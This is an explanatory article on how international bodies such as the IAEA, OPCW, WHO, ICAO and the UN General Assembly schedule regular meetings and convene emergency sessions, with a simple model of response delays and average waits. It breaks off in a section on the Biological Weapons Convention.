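# How Often International Regulators Meet and How They Convene in an Emergency

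## What international bodies are made of and how a response unfolds

International bodies regulate nuclear material, chemical and biological weapons, infectious disease, aviation and shipping mainly through meetings of their member states. How soon those states can meet varies widely. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear facilities, has a Board of Governors that meets at the request of any Board member, and the IAEA's *Rules and Procedures of the Board of Governors* normally require only 72 hours' notice. The parties to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) hold a conference every five years to review the treaty's operation. The United Nations traces this interval to Article VIII of the treaty.

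The Board is a limited group of states that runs an organisation from month to month, while the review conference brings together all 191 parties to the treaty to look back at how it has worked. Much of the difference in speed between international bodies comes from which kind of meeting has the power to act.

### The three organs

An international organisation usually begins with a treaty that sets out its tasks and divides powers among its organs. The textbook *International Organization*, by Rittberger, Zangl and Kruck, lists six kinds of organ, including courts and parliamentary assemblies. Three matter most for emergency meetings. The plenary organ is the assembly or conference in which every member state has a seat. The council, which some bodies call a board, is a smaller organ of elected or designated states that makes decisions between plenary sessions. The secretariat is the permanent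 staff, led by a Director-General or Secretary-General.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, has all three, and *Article VIII* of the Chemical Weapons Convention sets out their powers. The plenary organ, the Conference of the States Parties, adopts the budget, elects the council and appoints the Director-General. It may also decide any question within the scope of the convention, including how to deal with a state that violates it. The council has 41 members, who serve for two years. It supervises the secretariat and considers doubts about compliance, and it can ask a state to correct a violation by a set date. In cases of particular gravity and urgency, it must refer the matter directly to the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. The secretariat employs the inspectors. If their work raises a doubt about compliance that the secretariat cannot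 resolve with the state concerned, the secretariat must inform the council, and the member states decide what to do next.

At the IAEA, the council (the Board) has more power than the plenary organ (the General Conference). Under the IAEA's Statute, the General Conference admits and suspends members, approves the budget or sends it back, and confirms the Board's choice of Director General. On most other matters it can only discuss and recommend, unless the Board refers a question to it for decision. The Board has the authority to carry out the Agency's functions. Its members are the states most advanced in nuclear technology, worldwide and by region, and twenty-two others that the General Conference elects. The Director General works under the Board's control and must urgently report to it any fact that may require it to intervene.

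Although councils are smaller and quicker, states keep many large decisions for the plenary organ, partly for a legal reason. States are formally equal, and each has one vote in the OPCW's Conference and the IAEA's General Conference, cast by a delegate acting on its government's instructions. A state without a council seat has no vote on what the council decides. According to *An Introduction to International Institutional Law* (2002), the two organs also check each other, because a working council guards against deadlock in the assembly, and open debate in the assembly makes it harder for the great powers to use the organisation for their own ends.

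The other reason is that decisions made in the plenary organ, though slower to reach, tend to be easier to implement. Rittberger and colleagues argue that a council reaches decisions more easily because fewer states take part, but that it has more trouble getting the whole membership to comply for the same reason. They reason from incentives and give illustrations from the European Union (EU) and the UN, but no figures on compliance, so the argument describes a tendency. It does explain why governments may put up with a slow procedure when they could have designed a faster one.

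### Standing organisations and treaty conferences

The OPCW is a standing organisation with a headquarters, inspectors and a council that can meet between sessions of the Conference. Many treaties have much less. The clearest example is the Biological Weapons Convention, which covers a danger comparable to chemical weapons but has almost none of this structure. It has no international organisation to implement it, according to a background document that the Biological Weapons Convention Implementation Support Unit (2024) prepared for a UN conference. The Unit is part of a UN office in Geneva, and the parties agreed in 2022 to enlarge it from three staff to four. It supports meetings, keeps a database of requests for and offers of assistance, and helps states exchange information. The parties hold a review conference about every five years and, from 2023 to 2026, a three-day meeting each year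 in between. A state that suspects a breach can consult the other parties or ask the Security Council to investigate, but the convention has no council of its own that the state could turn to.

Environmental treaties often fall between the two models. Their highest body is a conference of the parties, a form that Fitzmaurice (2023) dates to the treaties that followed the 1972 Stockholm Conference on the Human Environment. Governments adopted it to manage those treaties more efficiently and flexibly. A secretariat and specialist committees usually support the conference, which can develop the treaty's rules over time without the full apparatus of an organisation like the OPCW.

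International bodies also differ in whether they make binding rules or give advice, and this distinction is independent of the first. The UN General Assembly belongs to a very large standing organisation, yet it can pass only non-binding resolutions, according to the Federal Judicial Center's *International Institutions*. Its decisions do bind members on the UN's own affairs, where it approves the budget and determines how much each member must contribute. In an emergency, governments have to work out how to comply with a binding decision, but after a recommendation each of them must still decide whether to act at all.

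### The vocabulary of meetings

Rules of procedure differ in detail from one body to the next, but they use much the same terms.

- A regular session is a meeting fixed in advance by the treaty, the rules of procedure or the calendar. The United Nations' *Rules of Procedure* have the General Assembly open one each year on the Tuesday of the third week in September.
- A special session falls outside that calendar, and someone has to request it. The OPCW's council, for instance, can request one of the Conference.
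- The convening threshold is the number of states, or the office-holder, whose request is enough to call a meeting. Any member of the OPCW can propose a special session of the Conference, but it needs the support of one third of the membership.
- The notice period is the minimum time between announcing a meeting and opening it: ten days for a special session of the General Assembly that a majority of members has requested.
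- A quorum is the number of members that must be present for a valid decision. The IAEA Board cannot decide anything unless two-thirds of its governors attend.
- Consensus means that a proposal passes without a vote as long as no member objects. On 22 May 2026 the president of the NPT review conference announced that consensus on the draft outcome document was not possible, which made it the third such conference in a row to end without one, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026).

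Consensus is a little less strict than unanimity, because states need only stay silent rather than vote in favour, but a determined minority can still block a decision. Some treaties therefore provide for a vote if consensus fails. When the OPCW's Conference cannot reach consensus on a matter of substance, its chairman must put off the vote for 24 hours and use the time to seek agreement. If that fails, a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting normally decides.

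### The stages of a response

Suppose that something dangerous happens and that the response depends on a meeting. Five stages then lie between the event and an effective response, by which is meant the point at which governments are actually carrying out the measures. First comes detection and reporting (D), which ends when the right people know what has happened. Next a state or an official requests a meeting and gathers whatever support the rules demand (R). Once the secretariat has announced the meeting, the notice period runs (N). Delegates deliberate and vote (V), and governments then implement the decision at home (I). If each letter stands for the time that its stage takes, the total time T is:

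T = D + R + N + V + I

In practice the stages overlap, although the formula treats them as sequential. Diplomats can negotiate a text during the notice period, and a worried government can close a border or shut a plant before anyone votes. When this happens, T is shorter than the sum of the stages.

Detection can be the longest stage of a response, and scheduled reports do not necessarily shorten it. Parties to the Biological Weapons Convention exchange information every year on several subjects, including outbreaks of disease, and each calendar year's data are due by 15 April of the next. If this were the only channel, news of an outbreak in early January could arrive more than fifteen months later. The exchange is meant to build confidence between states, not to raise an alarm. A secretariat with inspectors and a duty to report urgent facts is better placed to give early warning.

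The length of the request stage, R, depends on the convening threshold. At the IAEA Board, one member's request is enough, so R can be as short as the time it takes to send a letter. In the General Assembly, when a state requests a special session, the Secretary-General asks the other members whether they agree, and a majority must do so within 30 days. The session must then open within 15 days, so R and N together can last up to 45 days.

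Few bodies abolish notice periods, partly because governments need time to read the papers and send instructions. Under the IAEA's rules, governors must normally receive the provisional agenda and supporting documents at least 72 hours before a meeting, and as a general rule the Board does not vote on a proposal that has not reached them by the day before.

Of the five terms, a meeting calendar directly shortens only R and N. When a regular session is already in the diary, nobody has to request it. The wait until that session, W, can then take the place of R + N, and states can use whichever route is quicker:

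T = D + min(W, R + N) + V + I

Here "min" means the smaller of the two quantities. If regular sessions come at equal intervals and emergencies occur at random, W averages half the interval. If a treaty's parties met once every five years and had no way to meet sooner, they would wait an average of two and a half years. Annual sessions would cut the average to six months.

The frequency of regular meetings matters far less where special sessions are easy to call. For example, a council might hold a regular meeting every ninety days and be able to call a special session on three days' notice. The chance that its next regular meeting falls within three days of an emergency is one in thirty. Doubling the number of regular meetings raises that chance to one in fifteen, but still lets the council meet at most three days sooner. A lower convening threshold or a shorter notice period would speed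 up a slow body more than extra regular meetings would, provided that its members were willing to call special sessions.

Frequent meetings might also help indirectly. Delegates who met last month may arrive with a half-agreed text, which would shorten V. A secretariat that has to report to every session may spot trouble earlier, which would shorten D. Neither effect follows from the rules themselves, and states that meet often might also be tempted to put off a hard decision until the next meeting.

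Meeting schedules have little effect on implementation, which depends on national laws, budgets and political will. The voting rule, however, does affect it. Rittberger and colleagues observe that decisions take longer the closer a voting rule comes to unanimity, but that a state that ignores a unanimous decision is going back on its own vote. Governments in the Council of the EU, where the member states' ministers meet, were in that position until 1986. Majority voting makes a decision more likely but compliance less likely, especially by powerful states that voted against it. One compromise is to require a qualified majority of two-thirds or more. Another is to give powerful states more votes, as the International Monetary Fund does, although weaker states may then see the decisions as less legitimate. A voting rule that shortens V by a week can therefore lengthen I by months if the outvoted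 states are the ones that have to act.

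## How often the main bodies meet

Under its own rules, the UN Security Council should never go more than fourteen days without a meeting. The parties to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty normally go five years between review conferences. Most bodies that regulate dangerous technologies and diseases fall between the two, with councils that meet two to five times a year and plenary organs that usually meet once a year.

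### Legal rules and actual calendars

The table orders fourteen bodies roughly by how often they meet. They include the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the Executive Board of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), and the Maritime Safety Committee of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), which sets safety rules for shipping. The Montreal Protocol is the 1987 treaty phasing out chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

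The 2026 dates for the IAEA, ICAO and the World Health Organization (WHO) come from a draft calendar in the United Nations' *Report of the Committee on Conferences for 2025* (2025). These are planned dates, since the UN compiled the calendar in June 2025. The OPCW's 2025 dates come from its *Calendar*, and its 2026 dates come from a note its secretariat issued in March (OPCW, 2026). The last column shows the average time from a random moment to the opening of the next regular session.

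| Body | Rule on frequency | Recent calendar | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMF Executive Board | In continuous session | Several meetings in a normal week | A day or two |
| UN Security Council | No more than 14 days between meetings | No fixed sessions | At most 7 days, if members keep to the rule |
| IAEA Board of Governors | As often as necessary | 2026: 2–6 March, 8–12 June, 7–11 September, 21 September, from 18 November | 44 days |
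| ICAO Council | Permanent body, no set number of sessions | 2026: March/April, June/July, November/December | About 2 months |
| OPCW Executive Council | Regular sessions, and others as required | 2025: 4–7 March, 8–11 July, 7–10 October. 2026: 10–13 March, 7–10 July, 6–9 October | 65 days |
| WHO Executive Board | At least twice a year | 2026: 2–7 February, 25–26 May | 105 days |
| IMO Maritime Safety Committee | At least once a year | May and December 2024, June 2025 | About 4 months |
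| IAEA General Conference | Once a year, normally in September | 14–18 September 2026 | 6 months |
| OPCW Conference of the States Parties | Once a year, unless it decides otherwise | 24–28 November 2025, 23–27 November 2026 | 6 months |
| World Health Assembly | Once a year | 18–23 May 2026 | 6 months |
| Montreal Protocol, Meeting of the Parties | At regular intervals, in practice once a year | November 2025 | 6 months |
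| ICAO Assembly | At least once every three years | September–October 2022 and 2025 | 18 months |
| Biological Weapons Convention review conference | About every five years, by decision of the parties | November–December 2022, next due by the end of 2027 | 2½ years |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference | Every five years | August 2022, 27 April–22 May 2026 | 2½ years |

The IMF's Articles of Agreement require its Executive Board to be in continuous session at its headquarters in Washington. The IMF's plenary body, the Board of Governors, has only two entries in the UN's calendar for 2026, in April and October.

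Article 28 of the UN Charter requires states to organise the Security Council so that it can function continuously (United Nations, *Provisional Rules of Procedure*). Rule 1 of the Council's rules leaves the timing of meetings to the president but allows no more than fourteen days between them (United Nations, *Chapter I*). Sievers and Daws (2020) write in *14-day interval between Council meetings, as per Rule 1* that the Council began to disregard this limit within a year of its founding. After the pandemic closed UN headquarters, the Council went 90 days from 12 March 2020 without a formal meeting. Its members kept talking by video but did not treat those sessions as formal meetings.

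Few of the rules further down the table fix an exact number of meetings. The IAEA Board's rules set no number, but it usually meets five times a year, according to the IAEA's *Board of Governors* page. The WHO's constitution requires at least two Executive Board sessions a year, and the Board's 2026 calendar has two. The Maritime Safety Committee held three sessions across 2024 and 2025, one more than required. Most of these bodies could therefore meet more often without amending a treaty. They are limited mainly by the people, money and paperwork that meetings require.

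### The wait for the next regular session

When meetings are evenly spaced, the average wait is half the interval between them. For a body that holds n meetings a year, that is, in days:

average wait = 365 / (2n)

Five evenly spaced meetings would give an average of 36.5 days. Real calendars are uneven, though, and a random emergency is more likely to fall in a long gap than in a short one. If the gaps between meetings last g₁, g₂ and so on, the chance of landing in a particular gap is its length divided by the total. The average wait within it is half its length. Multiplying the two and adding up over all the gaps gives:

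average wait = (g₁² + g₂² + … + gₙ²) / (2 × (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ))

Because the gaps are squared, long ones count for a great deal. When all the gaps are equal, the expression reduces to 365/(2n).

The IAEA Board's planned opening dates for 2026 show the difference. To complete the yearly cycle, we assume that the calendar repeats after 365 days, so the first meeting of 2027 also opens on 2 March.

| Gap between opening dates | Days | Chance that an emergency falls in it | Average wait if it does |
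|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March to 8 June | 98 | 27% | 49 days |
| 8 June to 7 September | 91 | 25% | 45.5 days |
| 7 to 21 September | 14 | 4% | 7 days |
| 21 September to 18 November | 58 | 16% | 29 days |
| 18 November to 2 March | 104 | 28% | 52 days |

The squares of the gaps add up to 32,261. Dividing by twice 365 gives an average wait of 44.2 days, about a week longer than if the five meetings were evenly spaced. Four evenly spaced meetings would give 45.6 days, so the Board's fifth regular meeting barely shortens the wait.

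The reason is that the two September meetings are 14 days apart. Without the one on 21 September, the 14-day and 58-day gaps would merge into one of 72 days, and the average wait would rise by only 2.2 days, to 46.4 days. In general, a meeting that splits a gap into parts of a and b days shortens the average wait by a × b / 365 days. If the Board held the 21 September meeting in early January instead, the meeting would split the 104-day winter gap into two of 52 days and shorten the average by 7.4 days, from 46.4 to 39 days.

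The Board may have met a day or two later than planned in September 2026, since the UN invites its own bodies to avoid meeting on Yom Kippur, which fell on 21 September that year. A two-day shift would change the average by only about a quarter of a day.

The Board meets twice in September, before and after the annual General Conference, for reasons unrelated to emergencies. Before the Conference opens, the Board makes recommendations to it on the accounts, programme and budget. The Conference then elects some of the Board's members, and under the IAEA's rules the Board must elect a new chairman and two vice-chairmen at its first meeting afterwards.

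The WHO has a similar pattern. Its Executive Board prepares the agenda of the World Health Assembly and carries out the Assembly's decisions, so it planned to meet in February 2026 and again on 25 May, two days after the Assembly closed. If the Board kept the same dates the following year, its next regular session would open 253 days after the May one. The average wait from a random day to the next session would then be 105 days, compared with 91 if the two sessions were evenly spaced.

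Postponements can also lengthen the gap between meetings. The parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty met in April 2015 and were due to meet again in 2020, but the pandemic delayed the conference until 1 August 2022, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. *2026 NPT Review Conference*, a page from the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, lists the next opening as 27 April 2026. The gaps were about 7.3 and 3.7 years. From a random moment in those eleven years, the average wait for the next conference was three years, compared with two and a half on the nominal five-year schedule.

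### Resident delegations

Councils that meet often tend to have members who live nearby. The UN Charter requires every member of the Security Council to keep a representative at UN headquarters at all times. The IMF's executive directors work full time in Washington. Under the IAEA's rules, Board members must be ready to attend at short notice, which is far easier for a government with a permanent mission in Vienna.

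For example, *IAEA Board of Governors 2026* (2026), from the Australian Embassy and Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, lists Australia's statements to the Board that year and who delivered them. Diplomats from the Vienna mission delivered all the national statements, so nobody had to fly in. One of them, Denis Cairney, spoke at a special session on 2 March and again at the regular session that opened the same day. If the governor was busy, the rules allowed an alternate to take the seat.

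ICAO relies even more on resident delegations. Its Council is a permanent body under the Chicago Convention, the treaty that founded the organisation. The Council holds three sessions a year, each with a committee phase followed some weeks later by a council phase. In the 2026 calendar, these phases take up parts of most months outside August and September, a schedule that delegations travelling from national capitals could hardly keep up.

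Plenary organs depend much more on travel. The IAEA's *Rules of Procedure of the General Conference* require member states to pay for their own delegations. Every delegate also needs credentials from a head of state or government, or from a foreign minister, if possible a week before attending. Some councils also have non-resident members. States on the WHO's Executive Board must appoint someone with technical qualifications in health, often a senior official from the health ministry at home, who cannot spend much of the year in Geneva.

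Video links could narrow the difference, but governments disagree about how far to use them. In the UN's Committee on Conferences in September 2025, one representative acknowledged that missions with few staff might want to take part remotely, but argued that official UN meetings should take place in person unless member states decided otherwise for a particular meeting. The OPCW has gone further, and its 2026 calendar provides for attendance online as well as in The Hague at all three council sessions and the Conference.

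### Money, rooms and languages

Even when delegates are available, a formal meeting needs interpreters, translators and a room. The IAEA Board works in Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish. Interpreters must translate a speech in any of these languages into the other five, and the secretariat must provide resolutions, summary records and other important documents in all six.

A shortage of money can limit how many meetings an organisation can service. In 2025, the Committee on Conferences sent the General Assembly a draft resolution expressing concern about the effects of the UN's cash shortage. Measures to save money had affected meeting management and recruitment for vacant posts in the six language services. A representative on the committee warned that cuts to interpretation for regional groups would affect member states' work. The shortage makes a fuller calendar harder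 to afford, though this evidence does not show that any particular council cancelled a session.

Meeting rooms are also scarce. The General Assembly has barred its subsidiary organs from meeting in New York during its regular session unless it makes an exception, as it did for eight bodies in 2025. The OPCW's council meets in the organisation's own building, but its Conference meets at the World Forum, a separate venue in The Hague. The OPCW's calendar cites a July 2025 document for the council's 2026 dates and a December 2021 document for the Conference's, so states scheduled the Conference almost five years ahead.

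### Document deadlines

Rule 18 of the IAEA Board requires the Director General to send out documents of particular importance at least 45 days before the meeting that will consider them, rather than the usual 72 hours. The rule gives reports for the UN and draft budgets as examples.

A deadline of this kind can matter as much as the number of meetings. If a paper must go out d days before a meeting, the first meeting that can consider it is the first to open at least d days after the paper is ready. For papers that are ready at random times, the deadline adds exactly d days to the average wait, however the meetings are spaced. With the Board's 2026 calendar, a document covered by Rule 18 would wait an average of 89 days, about half of that because of the deadline. In practice the secretariat plans its work around the calendar and avoids much of this delay. An urgent paper on an accident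 would normally fall under the 72-hour rule for ordinary documents, which the Board's chairman can waive in exceptional circumstances.

The General Conference has longer notice periods. Members must receive notice of a regular session and its provisional agenda 90 days in advance, and the Board's annual report two months in advance. They can request supplementary items until 30 days before the opening. After that, they can still add an important and urgent item by majority vote, but the Conference must then wait seven days before considering it unless two-thirds of the members voting agree to move faster. The September 2026 session was planned to last only five days, so if an emergency had arisen the week before, members could have added it to the agenda and still run out of time to discuss it without that two-thirds majority.

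Another IAEA rule bars the Board from reconsidering a rejected proposal for four months, again unless two-thirds of the governors voting agree. Without that vote, a proposal rejected in early March 2026 would have had to wait past the June meeting until September.

These procedures are also part of what makes a fixed calendar appealing. When the IAEA Board has set the date of a meeting in advance, its rules require no further notice. Translators, delegates and officials at home can work towards the same date.

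### What the council can decide alone

A regulator's full membership can meet rarely if a council has the authority to make most of the decisions. ICAO's Assembly meets only once every three years, but its Council adopts the technical standards for international aviation. The IAEA's Board doesn't have to wait for the General Conference in September to approve safety standards for publication or safeguards agreements, which set the terms on which the Agency inspects a state's nuclear material.

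The five-year gap between review conferences of the Non-Proliferation Treaty is less worrying because the IAEA's Board, which meets several times a year, deals with suspected breaches of the safeguards rules in the meantime. The treaty has no council of its own and relies on the IAEA to verify that non-nuclear-weapon states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. The Australian mission's list has separate agenda items on safeguards under the treaty in Iran and Syria at the Board's March, June and September meetings in 2026. The Board has no power to settle the wider disputes over disarmament that occupy the review conference.

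The Biological Weapons Convention has no comparable council, but its parties meet every year, which cuts the average wait for a meeting to six months. The most recent meeting took place on 15–17 December 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will. The International Peace Bureau's *International Disarmament Meetings and Key Dates* (2026) lists the next one for 14–16 December 2026. A state that began to suspect a breach in January would still have to wait about eleven months for the next regular meeting.

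### What the average leaves out

The formula counts the days until the next regular session opens. It treats each session as a single moment, although the IAEA Board can meet for a week and add items to its agenda during that time. It also leaves out most contact between governments. For example, the OPCW's published calendar omits informal consultations, which delegates find in a weekly journal.

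Consultations can settle much of a session's business before it opens. For the OPCW council's March 2026 session, the Director-General issued the *Provisional Agenda for the 111th Session of the Executive Council* (2026) on 9 February, 29 days ahead. Delegates then held informal consultations from 17 February to 3 March. According to the *Tentative Programme of Work for the 111th Session of the Executive Council* (2026), the chair was to gavel through a group of items at the start of the session on 10 March, as agreed in those consultations. The formal meeting took four days, and the work around it lasted about a month. CBW Events' *OPCW institutional documents*, a list of chemical weapons documents, dates the report of the council's October session to 9 October, the session's last day.

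Groups of states also hold their own meetings. The G-77, a coalition of developing countries, has a task force in Vienna that coordinates its members' positions on the IAEA. The G-77's *Report 2026* (2026) lists three task force meetings in February to prepare for the March Board meeting. Between 6 August and 9 September, the group held ten more meetings on draft resolutions for the five-day General Conference. Three of these ten were open to delegations from outside the group.

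Committees fill some of the gaps between sessions. The IAEA Board's Programme and Budget Committee met in early May 2026, roughly midway between the March and June Board meetings. Its Technical Assistance and Cooperation Committee met on 16 November, two days before the Board. The biological weapons parties have scheduled a working group for 7–11 December 2026, the week before their annual meeting. A working group that meets so close to the main session can prepare a decision, but it does little to shorten the longest gap between meetings.

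The largest omission is special sessions, which can let a body meet without waiting for a regular one. The IAEA Board held three in the first half of 2026, which the Australian mission lists as extraordinary meetings. The one on 30 January came 31 days before the next regular session. The one on 2 March was on the day a regular session opened, and the one on 5 June was three days before another. Three meetings are too few to establish a pattern, but in two of these cases the governors were due to meet within three days anyway.

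## Who can call an emergency session and how soon it must sit

How soon a special session can open depends mainly on how many states have to ask for it and how much notice the others must get. The rules vary widely, even within one organisation. A single governor can call a meeting of the IAEA's Board on 72 hours' notice, while a member state that wants a special session of the IAEA's General Conference may have to wait four months.

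### The IAEA Board of Governors

Rule 11 of the IAEA Board's rules gives the chairman and the Director General the same right to call a meeting that Board members have. A state that proposes an agenda item must attach a memorandum explaining it.

An IAEA member state without a seat on the Board can call a meeting only on an urgent matter arising from Article XII.A.6 of the Statute, which lets the Agency send inspectors into a country to account for nuclear material and check that the country is not using it for military purposes. To get a meeting about anything else, such as the safety of a neighbour's reactor, the state would have to persuade a Board member, the chairman or the Director General to request one.

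In exceptional circumstances the chairman, or a vice-chairman standing in, can waive the 72 hours' notice. The chairman is also a governor who can speak and vote for a member state, so one government's representative decides whether to shorten the notice.

The 72 hours are a minimum. The rules give the Director General no deadline by which the meeting must open, except when the General Conference refers a matter back to the Board, as it can with the budget. The Board must then meet within 48 hours, and the normal notice period does not apply.

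The Director General draws up the provisional agenda in consultation with the chairman, and must include any item that an IAEA member requests, even if that member has no seat on the Board. Once the meeting opens, the governors can add, delete, postpone or amend items. A majority can therefore decline to discuss the matter for which one state called the meeting.

The Board has 35 members, so its two-thirds quorum is 24 governors. Most decisions need a simple majority of those voting for or against. If only 24 governors attend, 13 votes are enough, or fewer if some governors abstain. If 12 governors are absent, the Board lacks a quorum and cannot decide anything. Governments with missions in Vienna are unlikely to miss a meeting by accident, but a large enough group could stay away on purpose.

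Before the Board can vote on an emergency measure that costs money, the Director General must also report on how it would affect the Agency's finances and administration.

### The IAEA General Conference

The Board or a majority of members can require a special session of the IAEA's General Conference. Under the Conference's rules, a single member can start the process, but the Director General must then ask the other members whether they agree, and a majority must say yes within 30 days. The session must then open as soon as possible, and no more than 90 days later. The request stage (R) can therefore last 30 days and the wait for the opening (N) another 90, for a total of 120 days.

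Even with unanimous support, a special session requires at least 30 days' notice to members, and the notice rule does not allow the Director General or the Conference's president to shorten that period.

The IAEA's Board can request a special session without canvassing the membership, and it did so in 2019 after the Director General, Yukiya Amano, died in July. On 30 October the Board chose Rafael Grossi to succeed him from 3 December. The General Conference still had to approve the appointment but had already held its regular session for the year, so the Board requested a special session the same day it chose Grossi. The notice, the IAEA's *Provisional agenda* (2019), is dated 1 November and gives the opening as Monday 2 December.

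Thirty days from 1 November was a Sunday, so the Conference met on the first working day the rules allowed, one day before the new term began. Although the agenda had only one substantive item and the Board had already made its choice, the session opened 33 days after the request. It was only the Conference's second special session.

The agenda of a special session can contain only the items in the request for the session and any that the Board proposes. Members must receive it at least 20 days in advance. Once the session has opened, they can add other urgent business by a two-thirds majority, rather than the simple majority required at a regular session. The quorum is a majority of the members, a smaller proportion than the Board requires for its own meetings.

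### The UN General Assembly

The General Assembly can fix the date of a special session itself. Otherwise the Security Council or a majority of UN members, currently 97 of 193, must request the session, and it must open within 15 days of the request. The United Nations' *Rules of Procedure of the General Assembly* (2025) require 14 days' notice for a session requested by the Security Council and ten days' notice for one requested by a majority of members. The Secretary-General therefore has one day to send out the notice after a Security Council request and five days after a request from a majority.

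An emergency special session of the UN General Assembly must open within 24 hours of a valid request. Members must get at least 12 hours' notice, and the agenda comes with the notice. A majority of UN members can request a session, and so can the Security Council on the vote of any nine of its 15 members. A permanent member therefore cannot veto the Council's request.

The Assembly created these sessions during the Korean War. The Soviet Union was boycotting the Security Council in June 1950, when the Council called on UN members to help South Korea. The Soviet Union returned in August and could then veto further measures. On 3 November the Assembly adopted resolution 377 A (V), "Uniting for Peace". The resolution applies when disagreement among the permanent members prevents the Council from acting on an apparent threat to the peace, breach of the peace or act of aggression. The Assembly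 can then take up the matter immediately and recommend collective measures, including armed force if there has been a breach of the peace or an act of aggression.

The same resolution changed the Assembly's procedure to match, adding provisions on requests, notice and agendas, according to the United Nations' history of the rules. The threshold in the Security Council was originally seven votes out of 11. It became nine out of 15 when the Council grew in 1965, which lowered the required share from 64% to 60%.

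The 24 hours begin only when a request has enough support. If a single state asks for an emergency session, the other members have up to 30 days to agree, as they do for an ordinary special session. The only difference at this stage is that the Secretary-General must contact them by the fastest means available. R and N together could therefore last 31 days.

Going through the Security Council is usually quicker because its members are already in New York and can vote as soon as they meet. On 27 February 2022, eleven of them voted to call an emergency session on Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Russia voted against, and the session opened the next day. The Assembly can also adjourn an emergency session without closing it and let its president resume it when members ask, so states can return to the same subject months later without meeting the original threshold again.

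The agenda of either kind of session initially contains only the items in the request. Members can propose supplementary items for an ordinary special session until four days before it opens, but that deadline has already passed when an emergency session is called on a day's notice. During an emergency session, a two-thirds majority can add only items on matters that the 1950 resolution covers. The president can open a debate when one-third of the members (65 states) are present, but the Assembly needs a majority present to make any decision.

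### The OPCW's Executive Council and Conference

The OPCW's *Rules of Procedure of the Executive Council* (1997) closely resemble those of the IAEA Board. The chairman, the Director-General or any council member can call a meeting. Any other party to the Chemical Weapons Convention can call one to clarify an ambiguous situation or to raise a concern that another party may be breaking the treaty. These grounds cover most reasons a state might want an urgent meeting, so states outside the council have a broader right to call one than they do at the IAEA.

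The notice period is again 72 hours, but the chairman cannot waive it. The council can meet sooner only where the convention itself requires it, mainly when a party requests a challenge inspection. A party that suspects a violation can demand such an inspection at short notice at any site in another party's territory. The council must convene immediately after receiving the request, and in any case within 12 hours.

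In December 2024 the council met almost as soon as the 72-hour rule allowed. Syria's government fell on 8 December, leaving it unclear what remained of the country's chemical weapons programme. The next day the Director-General, in consultation with the council's chairperson, requested a meeting to brief members, which takes less preparation than a meeting to make a decision. The OPCW's *Notification of a Meeting of the Executive Council* (2024) set the opening for 15:30 on Thursday 12 December, so delegations had to receive it by 15:30 on Monday 9 December to have the full 72 hours' notice.

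The OPCW council has no quorum rule, but its voting rules have much the same effect because they count majorities of all members, including absent ones. A decision of substance needs two-thirds, or 28 of the 41 members, and a procedural one needs 21. An absence or abstention therefore has the same effect as a vote against, and fourteen members can block a decision of substance by staying away. At the IAEA, by contrast, an abstention makes a majority easier to reach.

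The OPCW's plenary organ is slower to convene, though faster than the IAEA's. Under the OPCW's *Rules of Procedure of the Conference of the States Parties* (2013), a special session must open within 30 days of a request from the council or one-third of the members, with 21 days' notice. The rules set no separate deadline for members to support another state's request. If the 30 days run from the day that state first asks, the notice period leaves about nine days to reach one-third, or 65 of the 193 members.

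The council draws up the agenda, and the Director-General must send it out within nine days of the request. The agenda can cover only what the request proposed, though members can add an urgent item by a two-thirds majority. They must then wait two days to consider that item unless the same majority agrees to consider it sooner. The convention, as reproduced in Lewik's *The Conference of the States Parties*, sets the quorum at a majority of the members.

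### The WHO and ICAO

Under the *Rules of Procedure of the Executive Board of the World Health Organization*, as amended up to 2008, members can call a meeting of the Board only if ten of the 34 jointly request it in writing and give a reason. The Director-General must then convene the Board within 30 days, and the agenda covers only the questions that made the session necessary.

When an event such as an epidemic needs immediate action, the Director-General, in consultation with the chairman, can call a special session and choose its date. Regular sessions require eight weeks' notice, but the rules set no minimum for urgent ones. Members can still insist on having the documents for 48 hours before they discuss an item. The quorum is two-thirds of the members, or 23.

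A government that wants an emergency session therefore has to find nine allies on the Board or persuade the Director-General. The Board's threshold matters less because the Director-General can declare a health emergency without calling the Board, after taking advice from a committee of experts. A special session of the whole World Health Assembly takes longer to convene. The WHO's *Rules of Procedure of the World Health Assembly* allow up to 90 days after a majority of member states requests one.

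Delegations to ICAO's Council are based at its headquarters, so its president can convene them quickly. On 23 May 2021, Belarus diverted a Ryanair flight to Minsk and arrested a journalist who was on board. The president called an urgent meeting, and the Council met four days later. ICAO's *Rules of Procedure for the Council* (2022) also allow the Council to approve some proposals in writing, without a meeting.

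The Council can also call an extraordinary session of the ICAO Assembly at any time. Member states can request one too, but the required number has risen since 1953, when ICAO's *Standing Rules of Procedure of the Assembly* set it at ten. Twelve states requested the first extraordinary session, held on 19–21 June 1961, according to the summary *International Civil Aviation Organization* (2009). They wanted to discuss enlarging the Council, and the United Kingdom proposed increasing its membership from 21 to 27.

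The threshold is now 20% of the membership, or 39 of 193 states. *The Assembly*, a guide from IFATCA, the international federation of air traffic controllers' associations, also gives the 20% figure. Because the threshold is a percentage, it rises as the organisation grows, and the twelve states that succeeded in 1961 would now need 27 more.

A body that has the right to meet at any time may still take months to do so. An amendment to ICAO's founding treaty came into force on 12 June 2026 and added four seats to the Council. ICAO's press release of 3 July, *International Civil Aviation Organization Convenes Extraordinary Assembly*, announced an extraordinary session for 19–20 November to fill them, giving members 139 days' notice. The election was not urgent, and the date let delegates combine the session with an air transport conference in the same building.

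### Biological weapons and the OSCE

A single party to the Biological Weapons Convention can force a meeting. Article V commits the parties to consult one another about problems with the treaty, and review conferences in 1986 and 1991 set out the procedure. A party sends its request to the treaty's depositaries, the governments of Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, which keep the official text and handle formal notices. The depositaries must hold an informal meeting on arrangements within 30 days of the request and a formal consultative meeting within 60 days.

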